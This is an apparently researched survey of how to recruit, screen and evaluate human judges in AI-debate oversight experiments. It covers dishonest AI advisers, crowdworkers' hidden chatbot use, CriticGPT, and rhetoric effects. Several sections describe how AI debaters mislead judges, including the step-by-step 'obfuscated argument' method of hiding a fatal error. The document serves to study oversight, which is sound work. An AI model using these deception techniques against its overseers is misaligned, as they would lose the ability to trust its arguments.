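| Average searches, debate / consultancy | 1.6 / 2.3 | 1.9 / 0.8 |
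| Average websites visited | 0.95 | 0.7 |

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function, which was given the number 8 and the base 3. The code subtracts 3 at each step, so the output is 222. It looks like a standard conversion to base 3, which would divide by 3 instead and give 22. A judge who searched the web for how to write 8 in base 3 would have found the wrong answer.

On other questions, the judges could see that something was wrong without knowing any programming. One adviser had to defend the claim that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence beginning with the word "I", and appealed to the function's "abstract" logic when the judge asked for evidence. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. One judge worked through the code step by step and reached one of the two answers without needing the debaters, so there was hardly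 any gap between that judge and the AI.

The team found the first set of questions too easy and moved to harder ones. It also switched to Claude 3 Opus, but the model refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes argued for the right answer when assigned the wrong one. The team removed those instructions and gave the model a step-by-step record of the code's execution. When the model had to defend a wrong answer, the team altered the record to support it. The arguments improved only slightly, and one adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5. On the harder questions, the model defending the right answer also made many more mistakes.

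The team dropped the design because it could not get the models to argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions, and both sides made too many errors on hard ones. In its postmortem, the team did not treat this as evidence against debate, because the experiment never produced the skilled, dishonest opponent that debate is supposed to overcome. The team had not tried fine-tuning GPT-4 for the task or using a model that had not been trained against lying, and it suggested that models that deliberately mislead would make such experiments much more practical.

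The judges also searched poorly. In several cases a judge searched only for the name of a variable, apparently without realizing that the programmer had made it up and it had no meaning outside the function. Search mattered because it was the judges' only independent source of evidence, as verified quotations were in the hidden-story experiments. A skilled liar could have invented a consistent but false set of rules for Python, and the judges could have discovered the lie only by looking up the real rules.

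A reader of the postmortem wondered whether these judges were representative of the people who would judge debates between superintelligent AI systems, and asked how the team had selected them. The reader pointed out that a judge could ask both debaters what to search for. This is a fair criticism of the judges as proxies, because a professional programmer supervising an AI would know how to look up a Python function even when the whole program was too complicated to follow. The judges may also have been influenced by their previous work, in which Khan and colleagues' software had checked the evidence for them. An hour of training in looking things up might have made them more realistic overseers without teaching them to program.

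### Whether a dishonest adviser can fool the judge

The NYU team used consultancy to check the experiment itself. If an AI knows much more than the judge, it should often succeed when it argues for a wrong answer. If it almost never does, the judge isn't facing the problem oversight is meant to solve, and high accuracy in debate on the same questions is little evidence that debate would solve it.

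The relevant number is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is dishonest, meaning assigned to defend the wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, so those sessions passed the check. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because a clumsy lie is a clearer signal than an honest argument that leaves some doubt. Those sessions did not pass, which may help explain why Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy with AI debaters.

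The NYU pilots failed the check more clearly, though on very little data. The average probabilities in the postmortem imply that five of the ten advisers were dishonest in the first pilot and only two in the second. They also imply that the judges caught both dishonest advisers in the second pilot, so the single wrong verdict came from a judge who distrusted an honest adviser. None of the seven dishonest advisers across both pilots fooled a judge. If each had been as convincing as Michael and colleagues' human advisers, the chance of this would have been about 3% (0.6⁷), assuming the seven cases were independent. The second pilot alone would be very weak evidence, since two such advisers would both fail 36% of the time.

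The check can mislead in both directions. For example, judges may catch every lie because they have found a good way to question the adviser, in which case the lies' low success rate shows that oversight works, not that the experiment is invalid. The NYU pilots did not test the judges without the adviser, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the judges did well because of good questioning, easy questions or incompetent lies. The judges' explanations suggest that all three contributed. Testing the judges alone would have identified the easy questions, and people who already knew the answers could have rated how convincing the lies were.

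Conversely, an experiment can pass the check for bad reasons. A judge who skims will fall for even a clumsy lie, and the researchers may mistake inattention for a gap in knowledge. Overall consultancy accuracy is especially ambiguous, since judges who always trust the consultant and judges who guess at random would both average 50%. Carro and colleagues' human judges scored 51.25% before consultancy and 48.75% after it. This is far below the 90% to 100% in the NYU pilots, but researchers cannot tell from the average alone whether the consultants misled the judges or the judges learned nothing.

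An adviser that can fool a judge without an opponent present may still be a poor debater. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Hiding evidence doesn't work in a debate, where the opponent can quote it, and they found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded. By conceding, a model tells the judge the right answer and inflates the accuracy of debate, so researchers need to read the debate transcripts even when the consultancies pass the check.

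## Recruiting crowdworkers, students, vetted annotators or experts

Researchers usually recruit judges from crowdwork platforms, universities, annotation companies or a particular profession. The choice affects cost, speed, how carefully the judges read, what they already know, and how much the researchers can find out about what the judges did during the task.

### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers take short paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They are the quickest pool to recruit from. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) recruited 2,500 people on Prolific in a single day, from about 168,000 active workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Crowdworkers are also fairly cheap. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid $15 an hour.

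A pool this large suits experiments that need many people who have never seen the task. But most participants do the task once, get little practice, and have no particular reason to care about the result. Some don't read carefully. In 2022, one research team found that less than 3% of its questionnaire responses were usable and blamed bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that later papers attribute most such responses to careless people. In an oversight experiment, careless judges pull the accuracy of every protocol toward chance, which makes good and bad protocols look more alike than they are.

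Quality varies widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. On both platforms they accepted only people whose earlier clients had approved more than 98% of their work. They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 MTurk participants for probable chatbot use. About 41% of the participants on MTurk and none on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of the MTurk participants were working together.

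Xu and Malkin could not confirm that the flagged people had used a chatbot. They relied on people's own admissions and on signs such as copying the survey's text and pasting in text from elsewhere. Some of those who admitted using a chatbot may have been clicking at random, but they would be poor judges too. An experimenter who reports only that the judges were "crowdworkers" therefore omits important information.

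### When a crowdworker secretly uses a chatbot

If a judge asks a chatbot for the answer without the researchers knowing, the experiment partly measures a second AI system that the researchers did not choose, rather than only a person assisted by their protocol.

In the extreme case, an AI agent completes the whole task without a person. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of survey platforms, which found that such agents made up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. The comparison's lead author works for Prolific, and the comparison used Prolific's detection tool. In a test that Retraction Watch describes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

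Partial help is harder to detect, because a real person is still at the keyboard. Most estimates of how common it is rely on self-reports or error-prone detection software. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with records of the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

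The 1% figure is reassuring for online research in general, but it may be too low for oversight experiments. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and judging a debate takes longer than a typical survey. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, including reading comprehension. The data covered only ChatGPT, and three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But the sample contained no one who rarely used ChatGPT, which would push the estimate up. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported chatbot use in text-heavy crowdwork at nearly a third.

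Even modest chatbot use can distort a result, and the direction depends on the condition in which judges use it. Suppose that judges are right 55% of the time alone and 75% after a debate, and that a chatbot would be right 95% of the time. If one judge in ten secretly relies on the chatbot in both conditions, the scores become 59% and 77%, and the apparent gain from debate falls from 20 points to 18. If they use it only when judging alone, the gain falls to 16 points. If they use it only in the debates, perhaps to avoid reading a long transcript, the gain rises to 22. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with the same proportional loss as the first case, in which chatbot help in 10% of responses shrank an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36.

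If a chatbot was trained on the text hidden from the judge, a judge who pastes the question into it might get back facts that the experiment was designed to withhold. Many of the QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them.

The usual safeguards do little about workers' use of chatbots. Researchers approved 99.6% of the chatbot-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, practically the same rate as for the rest, so a high approval rate is almost no evidence of whether a worker uses chatbots. Among submissions with a recorded payment decision, researchers also paid for all 60 in which a worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions. Prolific offers a check for AI-written text, but only for open-ended answers, and a judge's verdict is usually a choice and a number. About half of the assisted submissions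 included choices, ratings or exact answers.

Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, lists other measures, including identity checks and a bot detector that has monitored every question in a study since February 2026. The detector looks for non-human behavior, so it would probably miss a person who types in a verdict from a chatbot on their phone.

Xu and Malkin tested two simple countermeasures. On Prolific, they asked one group of 50 not to use AI and flagged nobody, compared with four people in the ordinary group. A difference of four people could easily be chance, but the request is easy to make. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, but this neither stopped chatbot use nor ensured careful answers. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

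One recommended way to detect chatbot use is to record judges' keystrokes, copying and pasting. In an oversight experiment, copying a whole debate transcript is a fairly clear sign, although a screenshot would leave no such trace. Asking people afterwards is much less useful. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted to using a chatbot, although the recordings had flagged five of them. Researchers can also require a written reason for each verdict, which gives them more to inspect, and supervise a few judges to see whether the unsupervised ones do suspiciously better.

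Because a few workers do most of the cheating, Sehgal and colleagues also recommend tracking each worker's quality across many studies. An experimenter who recruits strangers for a single study can't do this alone, but it is much easier with judges who come back every week.

### Students and experienced debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University during the study. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom also had debate experience, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They served as both debaters and judges. The university paid them by the hour regardless of their results, and leaderboards ranked them by the scoring rule described earlier.

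They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always human.

| Who argued, and how | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 11 points |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 17 points |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 16 points |
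| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 17 points |

With human debaters, judges did better in debate than in consultancy and reached their verdicts sooner. The difference in performance was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Judges did not take part equally in every condition, so Michael and colleagues also adjusted for who was judging. The difference was still significant, but only barely (*p* = 0.049).

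The adjustment does not account for differences in practice. The debates began in February, but the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June. When regular feedback sessions began, the participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning how to question a consultant. Some of debate's 10-point advantage may therefore come from the judges' greater experience with it. More practice with consultancy might have narrowed the difference, although the judges said that consultancy felt considerably harder.

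Judges were better calibrated in human debates than in the other conditions, but they were overconfident when they were most certain. When they claimed at least 95% confidence in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time, so a supervisor who acted only on those verdicts would still have accepted a wrong answer about one time in eight. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

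Michael and colleagues read the roughly 25 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what had gone wrong. Several causes could apply to the same debate. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use an important piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so nobody could correct the new reasoning. In consultancy, the main problem was that the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

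These mistakes show that judges who are not anonymous crowdworkers can be inattentive too. The participants knew the researchers, discussed their failures together, and competed on a leaderboard, yet they still overlooked clear arguments. Requiring one more round after any change of mind might have prevented some of the errors, even with the same judges.

Accuracy also varied widely within the group. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. The rest must have been well below the 84% average. With 19 participants, a few departures could change the result noticeably, and the group did change between spring and summer as students' availability changed.

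The main strength of this pool is skill at arguing, which made its dishonest consultants much harder to catch than GPT-4. The same skill makes the judges unusual, because debaters know which claims an opponent should have answered, and people who have had to defend wrong answers know how it is done. Six of the participants also belonged to the team running the study and presumably knew what it hoped to find. The results are best read as evidence of what practiced judges can do, since students with no debating experience might do worse.

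The work also took nearly a year from the first pilots to final results, partly because people had to read the stories and write the arguments as well as judge them. Researchers who use AI debaters can avoid most of that delay and have less reason to recruit from a debate team.

### Vetted annotators

Vetted annotators are contractors a company or research team selects and keeps for repeated judging work. Khan and colleagues hired 30 through Pareto, which finds people partly by referral. They asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid $35 an hour, including during training.

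The judges spent a week practicing on 24 easier questions, with the right answer shown after each, and another week on 24 harder questions without being shown the answers. Khan and colleagues then kept 21 of the 30 judges. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they considered poor. They did not select by accuracy, because a method meant for questions without known answers should not depend on an answer key.

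In the main test, the 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters or the consultant. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript made no difference to accuracy.

The 60% unaided baseline came from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because Khan and colleagues used the same 47 questions for both. They also varied which judge saw which question under which protocol, so neither protocol had easier questions or better judges. Debate also did well in their earlier trials, where accuracy on finished transcripts ranged from 86% to 92% across different questions and versions of the debaters.

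When judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the debater for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of those cases. The judge had been inattentive in 25%. Judges also differed less from one another in debate than in consultancy, where a dishonest consultant could mislead some much more easily than others. The results of a consultancy study therefore depend more on which judges are in the sample.

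Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in all, which took more than a thousand hours. At $35 an hour, the judges' pay came to at least $35,000. Each judgment took a little over nine minutes and cost a little over $5. This is expensive compared with a survey, but it paid for a group of judges who stayed for months and could try out successive versions of the experiment.

Keeping the same judges also has a drawback, because they adapt to the work they have been doing. The poor web searches in the NYU code-debate pilots may be an example. Judges may also learn a particular model's habits. Real overseers would too if they worked with one model every day, but not if they worked with a new one each time.

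### Why 84% and 88% do not rank the judges

Debate beat consultancy by 10 points in both studies. Pareto's annotators scored 88% and NYU's debaters 84%, but this doesn't show that Pareto's annotators are better judges, because the studies differed in other ways. The arguments came from people in the NYU study and from GPT-4 Turbo in the Pareto study. NYU's judges decided when to stop, while Pareto's always got three rounds, and the two teams filtered the questions differently.

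Both teams also tried an earlier version of GPT-4 as the debater, which allows a closer comparison. NYU's judges were right in 78% of those debates. Khan and colleagues used that version in their first trial with people, and their judges were right at least 86% of the time when reading finished transcripts. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the judges, because the two teams gave the model different instructions and it behaved differently. In the NYU debates, it used only about a quarter of the space available for quotations, and over a third of what it quoted was repetition.

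Differences between these studies therefore cannot be attributed to the judges alone. Michael and colleagues give a similar warning about the earlier QuALITY experiments in which debate did not help, because those judges had brief access to the story and saw at most one exchange of rebuttals.

Researchers can compare two pools directly by giving both the same finished transcripts, instructions and time. This adds little expense, since any number of people can read the same transcript. Xu and Malkin's drone survey shows why the comparison is worth making. Suspected chatbot use differed tenfold between two pools that many papers would describe with the same word, even though the questions and entry requirements were the same.

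### Experts who could do the task themselves

Unlike the students and annotators in the hidden-story experiments, an expert can often answer reliably without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this situation at OpenAI with people who review code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

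The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of most of the code. They could run the code, consult reference manuals, and decline a task, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They wrote some reviews from scratch and started others with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

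Code review has no simple answer key, so the researchers created one. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They also used a second set of answers with natural mistakes that an earlier rater had caught. Other contractors then compared reviews of the code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They rated how thorough each review was, whether it caught the known bug, and whether it contained invented or trivial problems. No contractor rated their own review, a sensible precaution because people in the study tended to overrate their own work.

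Reviewers wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT than without it. But CriticGPT alone was about as thorough as reviewers paired with it, and it caught far more of the inserted bugs than reviewers working alone. Reviewers mainly helped by removing false alarms, and they deleted the model's comments more often than they added their own. The pairs reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT alone, though still more than unaided reviewers.

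According to McAleese and colleagues, experienced programmers missed so much mainly because they made fewer comments when they had no help. Unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs were lesser reasons. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of thoroughness rather than knowledge. McAleese and colleagues were sure that some people could have beaten the model. Their contractors represented the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, not the best programmers, so the contractors' score without help doesn't show the best that experts could do.

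A judge who could do the task alone changes what the experiment measures. Suppose programmers find 50% of the bugs alone, the model finds 75% alone, and the two together also find 75%. A study without a model-only condition would report a 25-point gain from adding the model, but miss that adding the programmers did not increase the share of bugs found. The programmers might still be useful if they remove enough false alarms, so the study needs to count those too.

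Assistance can also do more harm to a skilled judge. Someone who is guessing, and right half the time, has little to lose from bad advice, but a programmer who would have judged the code correctly may change their mind because of an invented bug. Unaided judges need as much time and the same tools as assisted ones, or the difference between them may only reflect the extra time or tools.

Most importantly, the result shows whether AI can help a capable person notice more, which matters when overseers have too much work to check everything carefully. It is much weaker evidence about overseers who would not understand the bug even after someone pointed it out. The code in this study was also short, usually a single block, whereas current AI agents work across whole projects. A programmer who could check the 2024 examples without help might be unable to check a current agent's work, so researchers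 need to measure experts' unaided accuracy again for each new task.

Experts are the hardest judges to get in large numbers. At 50 minutes each, 400 expert reviews would take over 330 hours, while 400 verdicts at the pace of Khan and colleagues' annotators would take about 60 hours. The specialist studies described earlier had only 12 and 20 participants. Experts' verdicts are also an imperfect answer key. A second OpenAI contractor found a substantial problem in 6% of the answers that a first had called "flawless".

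### Matching the pool to the question

The table combines the figures above with some informed guesses, especially about bias, which none of these studies measured directly across all four pools.

| Pool | Cost and speed | Number available | Skill and commitment | Likely bias | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | About $15 an hour; thousands in a day | Over 100,000 on a large platform | Ordinary reading skill; uneven effort | Carelessness and hidden chatbot use | Does a simple protocol help ordinary people, or raters who label data in bulk? |
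| Students and experienced debaters | Hourly pay; months if they also write the debates | Tens at one university | Strong at argument; usually committed, but with changing schedules | Familiarity with debating tactics, and sometimes with the researchers' hopes | Can practiced judges detect a skilled human liar in a long exchange? |
| Vetted annotators | $35 an hour; two weeks of preparation, then about nine minutes per verdict | Tens through one company | Careful general readers who return for months | Habits from earlier tasks and familiarity with one model | Which of several protocols works best with the same careful judges? |
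| Experts | Probably the highest pay; about 50 minutes per code review | Few in any one field | Deep knowledge, but not always thorough | Ability to answer without the protocol, and too much faith in their own work | Does AI help specialists find more mistakes, and how high is the expert ceiling? |

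## Screening and training judges for skill and prior belief

People from the same pool can still differ greatly as judges. Researchers can test them and keep only some, teach them how to judge, or group them by what they already believe. Each choice changes the kind of overseer the judges represent.

### What to test before the experiment

An oversight experiment usually needs judges who know little about the subject but weigh arguments well and resist rhetoric. Researchers should measure these qualities separately, because people who are strong in one may be weak in another.

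Knowledge is the easiest quality to measure in a judge. Researchers can give candidates easier questions on the same subject, or ask each judge for an answer before the debate begins. Removing the people who do well preserves the knowledge gap between judge and AI, but it also removes those who can tell which arguments in the field look suspicious. Some of the people who remain will know the subject but have made a careless mistake.

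The most direct way to test how well candidates weigh arguments is to have them judge practice debates with known answers, on subjects they have not studied. A written test of critical reasoning is cheaper, but researchers then have to assume that people who do well on it also judge debates well. Dropping the judges who agree least with the others, as Khan and colleagues did, can remove people who are right when the majority is wrong, and it makes the group more uniform than a real workforce would be.

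To measure resistance to rhetoric, researchers can show candidates debates in which one side uses a trick such as needless jargon, and count how often each candidate agrees with that side. The side using the trick should be right half the time, or a candidate could score well by distrusting anything that sounds technical. A strict filter may still favor people who are suspicious of every polished argument.

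Such a test also needs many debates. With 20 debates per person, chance alone would typically move a candidate's score by about 11 points, while the main experiment on rhetoric, described below, found an average effect of less than 9. The test is therefore better for comparing groups than for choosing individuals.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one of them honestly, in front of a judge who did not understand it. The problems needed careful thought but little mathematics. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

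Barnes and colleagues first planned to show finished transcripts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but worried that even carefully chosen workers would rush. They switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still failed too often, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. They did not report accuracy for the two groups of judges, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

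They then aimed for a protocol that would let judges identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. To make this easier, the team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. A judge who caught a debater lying should rule against that debater, and could accept any claim that both debaters accepted. Judges could then look for a lie, which is easier than weighing two long cases. But if the honest debater makes a mistake that looks like a lie, the judge may wrongly rule against them.

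In later work, the team recruited judges through Positly, an online recruitment platform, and again got poor verdicts, partly because the judges were inattentive and reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how the team screened candidates for both skill and ignorance of physics. Candidates had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and miss at least one question on a physics quiz that was much easier than the debates.

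Measuring reasoning and knowledge separately was sensible, but neither test measures resistance to rhetoric, and five questions cannot distinguish people very precisely. Someone who gets 80% of such questions right would pass the reasoning test about a third of the time, and someone who gets 95% right would pass about three quarters of the time. The physics rule also admits a person who knows the subject well but makes one mistake.

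### Failures that better judges cannot repair

Many of the debates failed because of the tactics available to the debaters rather than careless judging. In the ice problem, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble in one claim and the ice alone in another. Each claim was defensible in one sense, but the conclusion followed only if the judge confused the two. A careful reader might notice the shift in a full transcript, but the team had begun to narrow each debate to a single disputed claim, so the judge might see only one of the two meanings.

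The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may ask what an earlier statement meant, and someone who has not seen the rest of the debate must answer. This would be a saved copy of the model for AI debaters, and could be a teammate who has read only the earlier part for human ones. This prevents the dishonest side from choosing whichever meaning has since become convenient.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes argued that better reading comprehension would not be enough to fix ordinary free-form debate. If two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the team let them give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. A debater gains from this only if they can lead the judge to a real mistake, and otherwise loses the points.

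But this works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks some other statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

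1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the error is in claim 1, and if A is true, it is in claim 2. Since nobody knows whether A is true, nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater then defends each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. An honest debater who picked 50 at random for the judge to check would have about a 5% chance of exposing the error.

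A judge could evaluate every one of those 50 claims perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict. The judge sees a long argument that passes every check and an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were correct and the opponent were dishonest, so judges who learned to distrust all long arguments would reject many correct ones. Random checks do work for short arguments and for arguments that stay sound unless they contain many errors.

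Barnes encountered a case of this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

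The evidence for the obfuscated arguments problem comes from worked examples, not a controlled experiment, and Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that the strategy works. Knowing the subject might also give judges some protection. Barnes said that someone who knew that arguments about energy are usually simpler would find some mechanics arguments suspicious, but that no such instinct would help in quantum physics. Screening out people who know physics may therefore make obfuscated arguments look more effective than they would be against a specialist. Judges without that knowledge are the better proxy for a future overseer in a field that no human understands well.

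Changing the protocol is a more promising solution. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is a theoretical proposal in which one debater breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to identify the false one.

Judges can also do little about missing evidence. In Khan and colleagues' debates, badly chosen quotations led to far more wrong verdicts than inattentive judges did, and better judges could have compensated only by asking for better ones.

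### How rhetoric affects verdicts

An obfuscated argument can mislead a judge who evaluates every step correctly. Rhetoric may also cause judges to evaluate the steps badly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured the effect of rhetoric with 369 people recruited through Prolific and 68 debates about four detective stories.

In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters presented facts from the story, argued for their accusations, and then answered each other. They could interpret the facts differently but were not allowed to invent any. The judges saw only the debate, not the story. Each judged one debate, with a $0.50 bonus for choosing the right side.

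Every story had one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts from its opening statement and organizes its later arguments around them.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a reasoning error, such as presenting two possibilities as if there were no others.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or technical language that adds nothing to the argument.
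- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and detail than the argument needs.

Liu and colleagues rewrote only the arguments and rebuttals of the side using the rhetoric and left the other side's text unchanged. The rhetoric supported the culprit's accuser in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half, so its effect did not depend on which side was right.

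| Who used the rhetoric | Judges | Share who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Judges chose the first speaker 17.2 percentage points more often when that speaker used the rhetoric than when the second speaker did. The average shift toward the side using the rhetoric is half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002).

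The average gain from rhetoric came entirely from the second speaker, whose share of judges rose from about 29% in the ordinary debates to 50%. Rhetoric did not make the first speaker more successful than in the ordinary debates, where 70.8% of judges already chose that side. This may be because the first speaker had less room to improve, or because the comparison with ordinary debates depends on just 72 people and four transcripts. The experiment is good evidence that rhetoric can change verdicts, but not that it helps both speakers equally.

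The study also doesn't show which kind of rhetoric works. The estimated shifts were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself. Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind, and the differences between the four could easily be chance. The verbose versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have been responding to that reason and not to the added length.

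The way Liu and colleagues chose the debates probably made the effect larger. They tested each altered debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the rhetoric and none switched away. They regenerated each rejected version until it passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of debates selected for persuasiveness, not the usual effect of long or technical arguments. But training an AI system to win debates would select for persuasiveness for much longer, so the effect could be larger in real training.

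The small number of stories is a more serious limitation. The 95% interval reflects variation among judges, but not the possibility that four other stories would have given a different result. The stories also differed in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 72%.

Having only four stories also makes the effect of speaking order hard to interpret. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may reflect the difficulty of the stories rather than an advantage to speaking first, because that side always spoke first in the same two stories, which were also the two that judges found easiest. Swapping the speaking order within each story would have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

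### Why self-reported expertise is a poor filter

Liu and colleagues asked judges about their experience judging and taking part in debates, and about their familiarity with detective stories and with the kind of rhetoric in their debate. None of these ratings predicted better accuracy or consistent resistance to rhetoric. Judges who reported high familiarity with detective stories were right 42% of the time, and those who reported low familiarity were right 58% of the time, but with so many comparisons, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

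This is good evidence against choosing judges by asking them how expert they are, but much weaker evidence that expertise doesn't help. Someone may read detective stories every week without being good at solving them, and nobody tested the judges' skill. The estimates are also consistent with a real benefit. Familiarity with the rhetoric had no effect on average, but the 95% interval for its odds ratio was 0.87 to 1.14, apparently for each point on a seven-point scale. Over the whole scale, familiarity could then cut the odds of siding with the rhetoric by more than half, or double them.

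Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, though they may have been no worse than the rest, since all 369 judges together were right only about 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of each story had suspected most. Even so, keeping only the confident verdicts would not have improved accuracy. Filtering by confidence worked well for Khan and colleagues, whose judges had weeks of practice and could rely on verified quotations.

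Noticing the rhetoric made judges resist it but did not make them more accurate. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But their accuracy was 52%, compared with 51% for the others. Since the rhetoric supported the right answer half the time, distrusting it led to as many errors as it prevented.

A filter for resistance to rhetoric could therefore leave accuracy unchanged. It might still be worthwhile if the verdicts are used for training, because an AI system is less likely to learn to use jargon if jargon earns it no reward. To improve accuracy, judges also need to evaluate the evidence behind the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues analyzed written explanations from 242 judges and found that those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This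 suggests that training judges to focus on physical evidence could help, but nearly all of those explanations came from the two easiest stories, so the difference may have little to do with the judges' method.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge may weigh arguments well on most subjects but badly on one where they already hold a strong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

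The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific about COVID-19 vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. From these they chose 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. They also selected for clear and consistent answers, so the groups represent people who can explain their views, not everyone who holds them.

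GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges marked a claim as true or false, read and responded to three rounds of argument, and then answered again. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
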